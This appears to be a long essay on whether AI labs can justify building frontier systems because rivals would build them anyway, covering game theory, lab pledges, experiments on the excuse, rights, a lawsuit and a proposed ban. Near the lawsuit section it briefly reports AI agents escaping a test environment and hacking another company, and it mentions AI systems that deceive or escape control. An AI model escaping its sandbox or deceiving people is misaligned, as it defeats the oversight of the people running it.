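How sure a lab needs to be that its rival will stop depends on the payoffs. Let p be the chance that B stops, and assume for illustration that the payoffs measure how much better one outcome is than another. In the assurance game, stopping is worth 5p to A, and building is worth 3p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so stopping is better if p is above one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, no value of p makes stopping better. If A in the assurance game thinks stopping alone would be terrible, and puts that payoff at −10 instead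 of 0, stopping is worth 15p − 10, and A needs to be about 85% sure that B will stop. Some officials may think like this. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that governments might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these same numbers for two countries, and argue that the first table is a mistaken picture of the second. They get from one to the other in three steps:

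1. They lower the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1. A race brings several separate dangers, including loss of control, misuse and preventive war, and it leaves less time for safety research.
2. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. The winner may not gain lasting dominance, because rivals could steal its models, sabotage its data centres or stay close behind.
3. They raise the payoff when neither races from 3 to 5, because countries that cooperate can reduce the risks together.

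The first step makes the race worse but leaves it a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is still the better choice for each side whatever the other does. The argument therefore depends on the other two steps. Someone who thinks that the first country to build superintelligence would rule the world, or that any cooperation would soon break down, can accept all the listed dangers and still see a prisoner's dilemma.

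They also decline to say whether a country should race if it is certain that its opponent will race no matter what. They consider that certainty unrealistic. The defence describes this situation, so their argument doesn't refute it in that case, but developers would still need to explain how they could be so certain. They mention in a footnote that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's dominance. If so, a country could be worse off when both race than when it alone stops, and it should then stop even if it was sure its rival would carry on.

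Companies are harder to classify than countries. A lab that continues after its rivals stop gains their customers, which makes its situation more like a prisoner's dilemma. But its staff would also die in a catastrophe that it caused alone, which makes its situation more like an assurance game. A lab's stated preferences are poor evidence of which incentive is stronger, because even a lab in a prisoner's dilemma gains when its rivals stop, and so has a reason to tell them it would stop if they did.

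The two games also call for different remedies. In an assurance game, verification may be enough, because each side wants to stop once it can see that the other has. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side still prefers to build after seeing its rival stop, so somebody has to punish whoever carries on. A penalty of 2 for building alone would cut that payoff from 4 to 2, and each side would then prefer to stop if the other did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want both verification and enforcement. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but admit that few concrete proposals exist.

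### What sincere use of the defence requires

If a developer builds only because others will, it should want that reason to disappear. It should therefore say publicly that it would stop if the others did, name those others, and say what would count as stopping. If it stays silent, rivals who build because they expect it to build have no reason to change that expectation. The promise doesn't require it to stop until the others do, so the developer gives up only the chance to build alone after everyone else has stopped, which it says it doesn't want.

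The developer should also work for an agreement that outsiders can verify, since it and its rivals have equal reason to doubt each other's promises. Verification is partly a technical problem. Frontier training still takes large data centres, which are fairly easy to watch, but better algorithms may let developers do more with less hardware, and inspectors might learn trade secrets. A lab that wanted a way out of the race would put money and good engineers into solving these problems, as it does with other obstacles.

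Finally, a lab that relies on the argument must not obstruct an agreement. It may oppose a bad one, such as a limit that a rival could easily evade. But if it finds a fatal flaw in every proposal that would end its lead, and never suggests a version it would sign, outsiders can reasonably conclude that it wants to build.

A lab that does all this without success can rely on the defence with a much clearer conscience. It would also have its strongest case for not belonging to Parfit's group of wrongdoers, because it would stop if its rivals did.

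### What the companies have offered

Anthropic has done most on the second requirement. Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026 and has since proposed a law that would bind every developer, including Anthropic. Asking for such a law comes close to promising to stop if others do. But he has explicitly promised to stop if AI can't be made safe, and that promise would not apply merely because Anthropic's rivals had stopped. The company's draft bill to override state laws also makes it harder to say that Anthropic has never stood in the way.

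Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both reportedly said they would stop if others did. These remarks meet part of the first requirement, though a remark in an interview is much weaker than a standing offer with named conditions. OpenAI has since gone further, with its chief scientist proposing common limits on base models.

Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 that asked every lab to pause training its most powerful models for at least six months. He launched xAI the same year. His actions are consistent with wanting everyone to stop and seeing that nobody had, but also with wanting his rivals to wait while he caught up.

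Other powerful people don't claim to want a joint halt. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta also trains large models, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In September, Donald Trump played down calls for a slowdown and declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A president with this view is unlikely to negotiate the treaty a lab might be waiting for, though the American labs could still agree on much among themselves or ask Congress to act.

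In November, OpenAI published the perplexity losses of its models, which show how well they predict text they haven't seen. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so lower is better. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes these figures, and the rate at which they improve, as some of the most closely guarded information at any frontier lab. OpenAI gave up this secrecy without any assurance that its competitors would do the same, and Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch".

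A disclosure like this is better evidence of good faith than a speech, because a lab that only wanted its rivals to slow down would have little reason to help them measure its progress. It also gives the labs a number they could base a limit on. But publishing a loss does not commit OpenAI to stopping. Zarkesh also accepts that OpenAI may expect such limits to suit it better than its competitors, and that loss is only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do, since later training and safety filters change the model's behaviour. Rivals could test OpenAI's intentions by publishing their own figures and asking what it would do next.

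### Zarkesh's letter

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a research infrastructure team. Zarkesh resigned partly because of doubts that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence, and published the letter about three months later, on 26 November 2026. In those months Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with safety researchers, journalists and people at other labs, and the doubts grew stronger.

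Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere, that the company selects altruistic people, and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But people who think their company is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromising on safety. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong a case Anthropic needed before it would risk falling behind.

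Zarkesh thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first, the company wasn't sure it should do capabilities research at all. Then it planned to stay near the frontier without speeding up progress. Later, it came to see progress towards AI that improves itself as desirable. Zarkesh also counts two policy reversals as concessions to competition: dropping the commitment to pause unilaterally, and backing out of a decision to end zero data retention, under which the company keeps no record of what business customers send to its models.

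On the other side, Zarkesh finds Anthropic's net effect hard to justify, despite giving it a great deal of credit for its alignment research, its work with politicians, its admission of outside evaluators and its recent delay in training. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic sped up the race by pushing the frontier, by producing models that Chinese companies could distil, and by pressuring OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improving AI. Zarkesh also thinks Anthropic's "dogmatic and hawkish" opinions of its competitors and of China got in the way of cooperation.

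Zarkesh thinks the speed and the hawkishness are connected. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. The more charitably it judges its competitors, the harder it is to defend its own acceleration on safety grounds. So it has a motive to keep judging them harshly, especially Altman and OpenAI.

The lesser-evil calculation shows how strong this motive could be. In the earlier example, the rival's risk was 30%, the safer lab's was 15%, and building lowered the total risk by 2.5 points. If the lab came to think the rival's risk was only 20%, then with a 0.3 chance of leading it would expect to remove only 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points of risk, less than the 2 points it added by speeding up the field. Building would then do more harm than good, and the lab would have lost its reason for existing only because it had formed a better opinion of its rival.

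Individual employees feel this too. Zarkesh was proud of the work and found it deeply unsettling to think it might have made the world worse. That possibility became harder to dismiss as competitors came to share many of Anthropic's worries about AI. As Zarkesh describes it, "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". Zarkesh saw the full extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving.

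Zarkesh doesn't ask Anthropic to close, and concludes in the letter that the company could use its position to do a great deal of good without relying on a low opinion of its competitors. But any agreement to slow down will have flaws, suit some labs better than others, and leave room for judgement even with outside evaluators. Each lab will have to trust the others to keep to the spirit of the agreement. Zarkesh fears that Anthropic will find this trust especially hard, and that there will always be a reasonable argument against any proposed agreement. Even Anthropic may be unable to tell whether it is objecting to an agreement's flaws or to losing its lead.

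The best reply is that the distrust may be warranted, even if labs have a motive to believe it is. Several of Anthropic's founders worked at OpenAI and formed their opinion of its leaders first-hand. As later evidence, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI disbanded its team for aligning superintelligence in 2024, and that it reportedly broke its commitment to give the team 20% of the computing power it had secured. A lab that trusted such a rival's word and stopped could end up stopping alone, which is the worst outcome in both games. Goodwill won't sustain an agreement for long if labs can cheat without being caught.

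This is a strong reply to anyone who wants the labs simply to trust one another, but a much weaker reason to resist an agreement with inspections, because a lab gains more from inspecting rivals it distrusts. OpenAI could also say that Anthropic's word isn't reliable, since Anthropic withdrew its own commitment to pause. If Anthropic is worried about bias, it could ask people with no stake in the company how far its competitors can be trusted.

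Zarkesh describes no meeting or document in which distrust of OpenAI changed a decision, so the letter is good evidence of how one well-placed employee came to see the company, but weaker evidence of why the company acts as it does. People who resign also have a motive to believe they were right to go. But outsiders can test Zarkesh's account. If it is correct, Anthropic will object to one workable proposal after another, and its objections will be strongest where it has most to lose.

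### Experiments on the excuse

Economists have tested whether people behave worse when they can tell themselves that someone else would do the same. *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013) reports the best-known experiment on markets and morals, which offered people money to let a mouse die. When participants decided alone, 45.9% were willing to have the mouse killed for €10, compared with 75.9% who were willing to do it for €10 or less when they bought and sold in a market where each trade killed a mouse. Traders may have been more willing because they told themselves that someone else would make the deal.

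Other economists disputed the result. Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that the data supported the opposite conclusion. Bartling, Fehr and Ozdemir (2023), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, replicated the main effect but noticed that people who decided alone had done so once, while traders had decided repeatedly. They added treatments to separate the two factors and found that repetition rather than the market caused the change.

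The mouse experiment was an imperfect test of the excuse anyway, because each person could trade only once, so at least one person in each pair of traders could reduce the number of deaths by refusing. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman designed an experiment in which refusing would change nothing. They recruited 381 people in Amsterdam, with an average age of 21. To control for repetition, 81 of them made decisions alone, as many times as the others traded. The other 300 traded in groups of five buyers and five sellers. Every trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. The first trades gave the buyer and seller €3.80 to share, but the last gave them only €0.20.

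Some of the markets limited how often each person could trade, so a person who refused to trade lowered the total that the group could reach. In markets without a limit, anybody else could make the trade instead.

| Limit on each person | Trades, as a share of what purely selfish people would make | Participants who tried to trade for the last €0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| One trade | 75.5% | 16% |
| Three trades | 78.3% | 32% |
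| None | 99% | 83% |

In the market without limits, the last three trades cancelled €4.50 in donations and earned the traders a total of €0.60. When Ziegler and colleagues formed groups only from participants with a moderate concern for the donations, those groups still made 99.8% of the possible trades, so a market can produce this outcome without any especially callous traders.

They also tested whether the belief that others would trade caused people to trade. Before the thirteenth of fifteen possible trades, they told some participants about an earlier session in which an average of 8.5 traders had tried to make that trade, and told others about a session in which nobody had. Among the 100 participants who had the first chance to make an offer, 70% tried to trade after hearing about the busy session and 44% after hearing about the quiet one. On a small scale, the premise is self-fulfilling,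 because people who expect others to trade are more likely to trade, which gives the others a reason to expect it. The participants' reasoning is less clear, since in related sessions their estimates of the chance that their own choice would matter were unrelated to how many others they expected to trade.

A clear social norm may weaken the excuse. Bartling and Özdemir (2017), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, reported that people didn't use it when a norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Without such a norm, people were more likely to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place. The 2023 version was more cautious, saying that the data were consistent with the possibility that a clear norm "can limit" the excuse. The UNICEF experiment is a reason for their caution. Its participants rated cancelling a donation for €1 as somewhat inappropriate on average, with similar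 ratings in all three markets, yet nearly every possible trade went ahead in the market without limits. Perhaps "somewhat inappropriate" is too weak a norm to stop people. If so, it matters whether people in the AI industry regard building dangerous systems as forbidden or merely regrettable.

Other experiments ask how people judge someone who could have been replaced. In the work behind *If not me, then who?*, Sarah Wu and Tobias Gerstenberg told participants about a village where a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor build a ship together. Each had between none and three possible replacements. If each replacement would have been available with probability p, the chance that at least one of n could have stepped in is

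1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 50%, the probability is 50% with one replacement, 75% with two and 87.5% with three, so the first makes the most difference. The judgements followed this pattern. In the first experiment, 50 people rated the craftspeople's responsibility for the ship from 0 to 100. The fitted model gives a rating of about 88 if nobody could have replaced the craftsperson and about 60 if others were certain to. Even complete replaceability removed less than a third of the responsibility, and the ratings of 18 of the 50 people were more consistent with replaceability making no difference.

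The findings don't transfer easily to blame. All the outcomes were good, and although Wu and Gerstenberg expect the same pattern for bad ones, they didn't test it. They also measured causal responsibility rather than blame. Another 50 people judged gears in a machine instead of craftspeople, and they too gave lower ratings to parts with more spares, even though a gear can't do wrong. In *Corrigendum to 'If not me, then who?'*, Wu and Gerstenberg say they did not assign people to the two groups at random, which makes the groups harder to compare but doesn't affect the pattern within each.

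A frontier lab differs from the carpenter because it also affects what others do. In three experiments, *Responsibility for influencing others* (Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, 2026) found that people assign more responsibility to those who can influence others, and more still if they know about their influence. A lab that claims to be leading a race to the top is claiming to influence others knowingly. People who judge this way would not hold it much less responsible just because another lab could replace it.

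These experiments show how people act and make moral judgments, but they can't establish whether an act is wrong, because most people could act wrongly or misjudge. A psychological explanation of an argument's appeal doesn't refute the argument. In the UNICEF experiment, the researchers paid participants for guessing the most common answer in their session, so the ratings don't measure each person's own moral view.

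The experiments are more useful for judging how much weight to give the opinion of the many intelligent and conscientious people at frontier labs who find the replaceability defence convincing. Students in Amsterdam acted on similar reasoning for a share of €0.20, even though they expected their peers to disapprove. If people give in to the excuse so readily when so little is at stake, its appeal to people with careers and shares in an AI company is weak evidence that it is sound.

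Philosophers would still disagree about whether the students did wrong. In the market without limits, each student could correctly say that the trade would have gone ahead anyway. Philosophers who accept premise 3 will conclude that none of the students did wrong by trading. Those who reject it will point out that ten people cancelled nearly every donation they could, and that they could have saved all the donations by not trading.

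## What wrong is left for outsiders to prevent

Suppose a developer has everything it needs for the replaceability defence. Its rivals would carry on without it, they are more reckless, and it has no better way to protect people. It may then build, and protesters, judges and legislators might conclude that they have no wrong to prevent. But the defence could leave any of four results:

1. Nobody does anything wrong.
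2. The developer is justified but still infringes the rights of the people it puts at risk.
3. The developers do wrong together, although no single developer does.
4. The developer does no wrong, but the reckless rival it points to does.

### No wrong by anyone

Nobody is doing wrong only if the defence works for every lab, and the safer-builder version can't, because the most reckless lab has no worse rival. In the earlier example, the rival had a 30% chance of causing a disaster and the safer lab 15%. If the rival stopped, the safer lab would lead and the risk would fall to 15%, so the rival makes things worse by building. The rival may sincerely believe it is the more careful lab, but that would only excuse the wrong. A lab that uses the safer-builder version is therefore accusing another lab of a wrong that outsiders could prevent.

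The no-difference version could apply to every lab at once if all of them were equally careful and each was sure to be replaced. Outsiders would then face a danger without a wrongdoer, as people who live below a glacier do. But this also requires that premise 3 is true, that the labs infringe nobody's rights, and that they do no wrong as a group.

### Infringing a right and violating it

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguished infringing a right from violating it. If you have a right that I not do something, I infringe that right by doing it, and I violate the right if doing it is also wrong. In one of her examples, a child will die without a drug, and the only supply is in a locked box on the porch of someone who is out of town. A neighbour who breaks open the box infringes the owner's rights but doesn't violate them. She still ought to pay for the box and the drug, and if she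 refuses, she commits a new wrong.

If people have a right not to be exposed to a serious risk of death without their consent, a lab infringes that right even when it is justified in building frontier AI. The lab doesn't wrong them by building, but it may wrong them by taking avoidable risks, hiding what it knows, or leaving the people it harms without compensation. Outsiders can therefore demand tests, disclosure and insurance without disputing that the lab is justified in building.

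Insurance is the hardest of these to supply. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against five AI developers, cites a warning in Anthropic's amended share prospectus that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A lab that can't pay for the damage has more reason to spend money on precautions than the neighbour does, since she can buy a new box.

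Some philosophers reject Thomson's distinction. They think rights have exceptions built in, so the owner never had a right to keep the drug from a dying child, and a lab whose work is justified infringes no one's rights. They then have to explain why the neighbour should pay the owner. They could say that she shouldn't make the owner bear the cost of her rescue, however good her reasons, and that a lab likewise shouldn't make the public bear the cost of its work.

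### Fighting back against someone who is justified

People put at risk by a justified lab may want to do more than demand compensation. Jeff McMahan discusses a wartime case in which a pilot on the just side is about to bomb an important military target. The bombing will kill a few innocent people who live next door, but it will save many more. McMahan holds that the pilot is not liable to attack because his act is justified, meaning that he has not forfeited his right not to be killed.

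Philosophers disagree about whether the neighbours may shoot him down anyway. The neighbours haven't forfeited their rights either, and expecting them to stand still and die for other people's benefit seems like a lot to ask. A passer-by with an anti-aircraft gun has no such excuse. If she shoots down the pilot, she kills someone who isn't liable, and more innocent people die than if she had done nothing.

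A frontier lab endangers everyone, so members of the public are both neighbours and passers-by. But if the lab's safer-builder defence is sound, they would gain nothing by stopping it, because its rival would then expose them to a greater danger. They would be like neighbours who shot down the pilot and then died from the weapons he had come to destroy. The exceptions are people whom the lab's system would kill before the rival's system arrived, and they might have a complaint of their own.

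If lab staff are justified in their work, McMahan's view rules out violence against them, but it gives a company much less protection from a law. The pilot has a right not to be killed, while it is doubtful that a company has any right to train a particular model, so a legislature doesn't have to show that the company has forfeited such a right. The legislature still needs a good reason to act, and it lacks one if the law would only let a worse developer take the lead.

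### A wrong that the labs do together

In 1987 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a stream of traffic that is moving too fast. Each driver has to take the others' speed as given, and anyone who slowed down alone would cause a crash, so each is right to keep up. But the drivers as a group are doing wrong, because they could all slow down together. Parfit came to a similar conclusion about his two assassins.

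A critic could reasonably ask who has done this wrong, since the drivers can't talk to one another and never decided anything together. Perhaps "the group does wrong" only means that it would be better if everyone slowed down. The objection is weaker for frontier labs, because there are few of them and their leaders talk to one another. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the White House accord of September 2026, although EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that it sets no mandatory timeline and no sanctions.

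The labs may, however, face legal trouble if they slow down together. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users from two states have sued, claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google broke competition law by publicly agreeing to slow down. If the users won, the labs could no longer end the group's wrong by agreement. Outsiders would have to end it for them through a statute or court order, since a company that slows down to comply with one is not conspiring with its rivals.

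Outsiders who want to end a wrong of this kind have to act on the whole group. A police officer who makes one car in fast traffic brake hard causes the crash that its driver was avoiding by keeping pace. Lowering the speed limit for everyone avoids that crash, and outsiders can justify it without showing that any particular driver was at fault.

### Stopping Jim and disarming the captain

The same difference is clearer in Williams's story of Jim, who can save nineteen captives by shooting one himself. Suppose a second visitor is there. If she knocks the gun out of Jim's hand, she stops a man who was probably justified and leaves the wrongdoers, the captain and his soldiers, free to shoot all twenty. If she disarms them instead, nobody dies and Jim has no reason to shoot.

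Outsiders who stop only the safest lab are like the visitor who grabs Jim's gun. If the safer-builder defence is sound, they raise the risk. A limit that binds every lab is more like disarming the captain, because it prevents both the rival and the group from doing wrong and removes the safer lab's reason for endangering anyone.

Disarming the captain also changes what Jim may do. If he shot a captive after the soldiers had lost their guns, he would be a murderer. Similarly, if a law stopped only the reckless rival, the safer lab could no longer say that its 15% risk was averting a 30% one. It would be imposing the 15% risk for other reasons, so the law has to cover the safer lab too.

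A developer can't use the replacement argument against a legal limit that binds all labs. Premise 1 is that if the developer doesn't build, someone else will. That is false where the limit works, because the law stops the other labs too.

The developer may have other objections, such as that the limit would delay new medicines or give officials too much power. Those arguments may be good, but they would be just as good if the developer had no rivals. The developer could also argue that the limit won't work, and then it matters again whether someone else would build the AI.

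Suppose the visitor can try to disarm the captain only if Jim doesn't shoot, and that all twenty captives die if she fails. If her chance of success is p, then 20 × (1 − p) captives will die on average, compared with one if Jim shoots, so she should try only if p is above 95%. Legislators, however, can write a limit that takes effect for everybody on the same day, so they don't have to ask the safer lab to stop before finding out whether they can stop the others.

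### Developers in other countries

A legislature can do that only for developers it has power over. An American law would leave Chinese companies free to continue, so an American lab could say that the visitor has disarmed Jim and two of the soldiers but not the captain. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Representative Greg Casar says that some people, including some in the tech industry, have objected on these grounds to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

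Some lab leaders have put the same condition on their support for a pause or slowdown. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Demis Hassabis said he would back a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused too, and Dario Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. A national limit would meet only part of Hassabis's condition and none of Amodei's.

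The objection revives the no-difference version only if foreign developers would build much the same systems at about the same time. That is unlikely, since Chinese companies trail the American labs, learn from their models and have far less computing power.

The safer-builder version of the argument can still hold after a long delay, so it is the more serious problem. It applies again if a foreign developer would still build a dangerous system, would be reckless enough, and would be less likely to cause a disaster if the American lab kept building. The foreign developer would also have to finish its system before anything else stopped it.

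Even a small chance of stopping the foreign developer can make a national limit worthwhile. In the earlier example, the total risk was 30% if the safer lab stayed out and 27.5% if it built. Suppose the rival that poses the 30% risk is a Chinese company, and a national limit creates a chance x that an agreement or some other measure stops it before it finishes. The risk under the limit is 30% × (1 − x), which is lower than 27.5% if x is above about 8%. The visitor in the square needed a 95% chance of success because Jim's shot would save nineteen people out of twenty. Building prevents much less of the harm in this example, so the alternative can be much less certain.

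If the chance of stopping the Chinese company were only 3%, the risk under the limit would be 29.1%, and the American lab would again have a defence, though a weaker one than it started with. It could no longer point to its American rivals, and it would have shown at most that somebody in America should build, not that five companies should race. A government that accepted the argument could allow one closely supervised project and stop the rest.

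### The lawsuit of 12 November 2026

Four nonprofit groups have asked San Francisco Superior Court to stop several AI developers at once. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They deny that "someone else would build it" is a defence. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) quotes them as writing that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

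According to EconoTimes, they want two court orders. One would bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best on the day of filing. The other would stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful, which include developing superintelligence and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. The day after the filing, no company had filed a response and no court had ruled.

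The suit covers most of the rivals that these companies have cited to justify building AI, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. If a judge granted the orders against all five defendants, none could say that the other four would take over its work. Bot Mutiny reports that in September Florida's attorney general sought a narrower order, which would stop only OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI could answer that Anthropic and Google would take over its work, though for the safer-builder version of the argument it would also have to show that they are more reckless.

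The San Francisco orders would still leave gaps. A court order of this kind binds the companies in the case, so American companies the groups didn't name could carry on, and so could every Chinese developer. Because the orders would freeze the defendants at their November level, others could catch up and then overtake them. As EconoTimes describes them, neither order would take existing models out of use.

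A partial victory might be worse than either outcome. Much of the groups' evidence consists of the developers' own warnings. In their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs quote Sam Altman as saying that AI will probably "lead to the end of the world", and cite Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". They have only an acknowledgement of "many important concerns" from Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta. A judge who gave these statements a lot of weight might restrain the companies that had been frank and let a quieter one continue. If the frank companies were also the more careful ones, the ruling would stop them and leave a less careful company free to build. The plaintiffs also have evidence that doesn't depend on executives' candor, including AI agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July and hacked another company.

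### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A statute can cover developers nobody has thought to sue. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence but has not become law. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

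The bill would also temporarily stop anyone from developing a system trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would apply to any "person or entity", with up to 20 years in prison for people and the "corporate death penalty" for companies. This would cover nearly every replacement inside the United States. If Anthropic closed and its researchers founded a new company the next day, the law would bind that company too. George's zealot couldn't take the job, because no American laboratory could legally offer it.

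Better algorithms could let a developer get around a limit on computing power, but the bill partly addresses this by also listing six "precursor" characteristics, including the ability to deceive people, help design weapons, or automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical reading of the text, explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them. The ban on funding might stop a closed lab's investors from funding a lab abroad, though that would depend on how far American courts applied it.

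Reason objects that the bill would outlaw systems already in use, since its sponsors say today's models can automate research and hack into computers. It also points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. These are serious objections to the drafting, and a narrower definition might answer the first. They don't help a lab that relies on the replacement argument, because an overbroad ban would stop its American rivals too.

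Some employees of frontier labs want such a ban. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, endorsed the bill and called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. An engineer who believes that quitting would change little can consistently expect a law binding every lab to have a large effect.

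The bill's main gap is foreign developers. Its sponsors want the United States to pursue international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. But the bill could only direct American officials to seek an agreement, not make another government sign one. According to Roll Call, Donald Trump repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI the day before the bill appeared. The American pause would start immediately, but negotiations might take years, and until they finished a lab could still argue that a foreign rival would build superintelligence first. That argument would be weaker if export controls kept the rival short of chips.

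The charters could also revive the defence at home. Once the department had licensed several companies, each could again say that another would build whatever it declined to build. But a company would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. If the department refused every company permission for a system because it was too dangerous, none could claim that a competitor was about to build it lawfully. If the department refused one company but approved the system for a competitor with weaker safeguards, the refused company would have a fair complaint, which it should take to the department.
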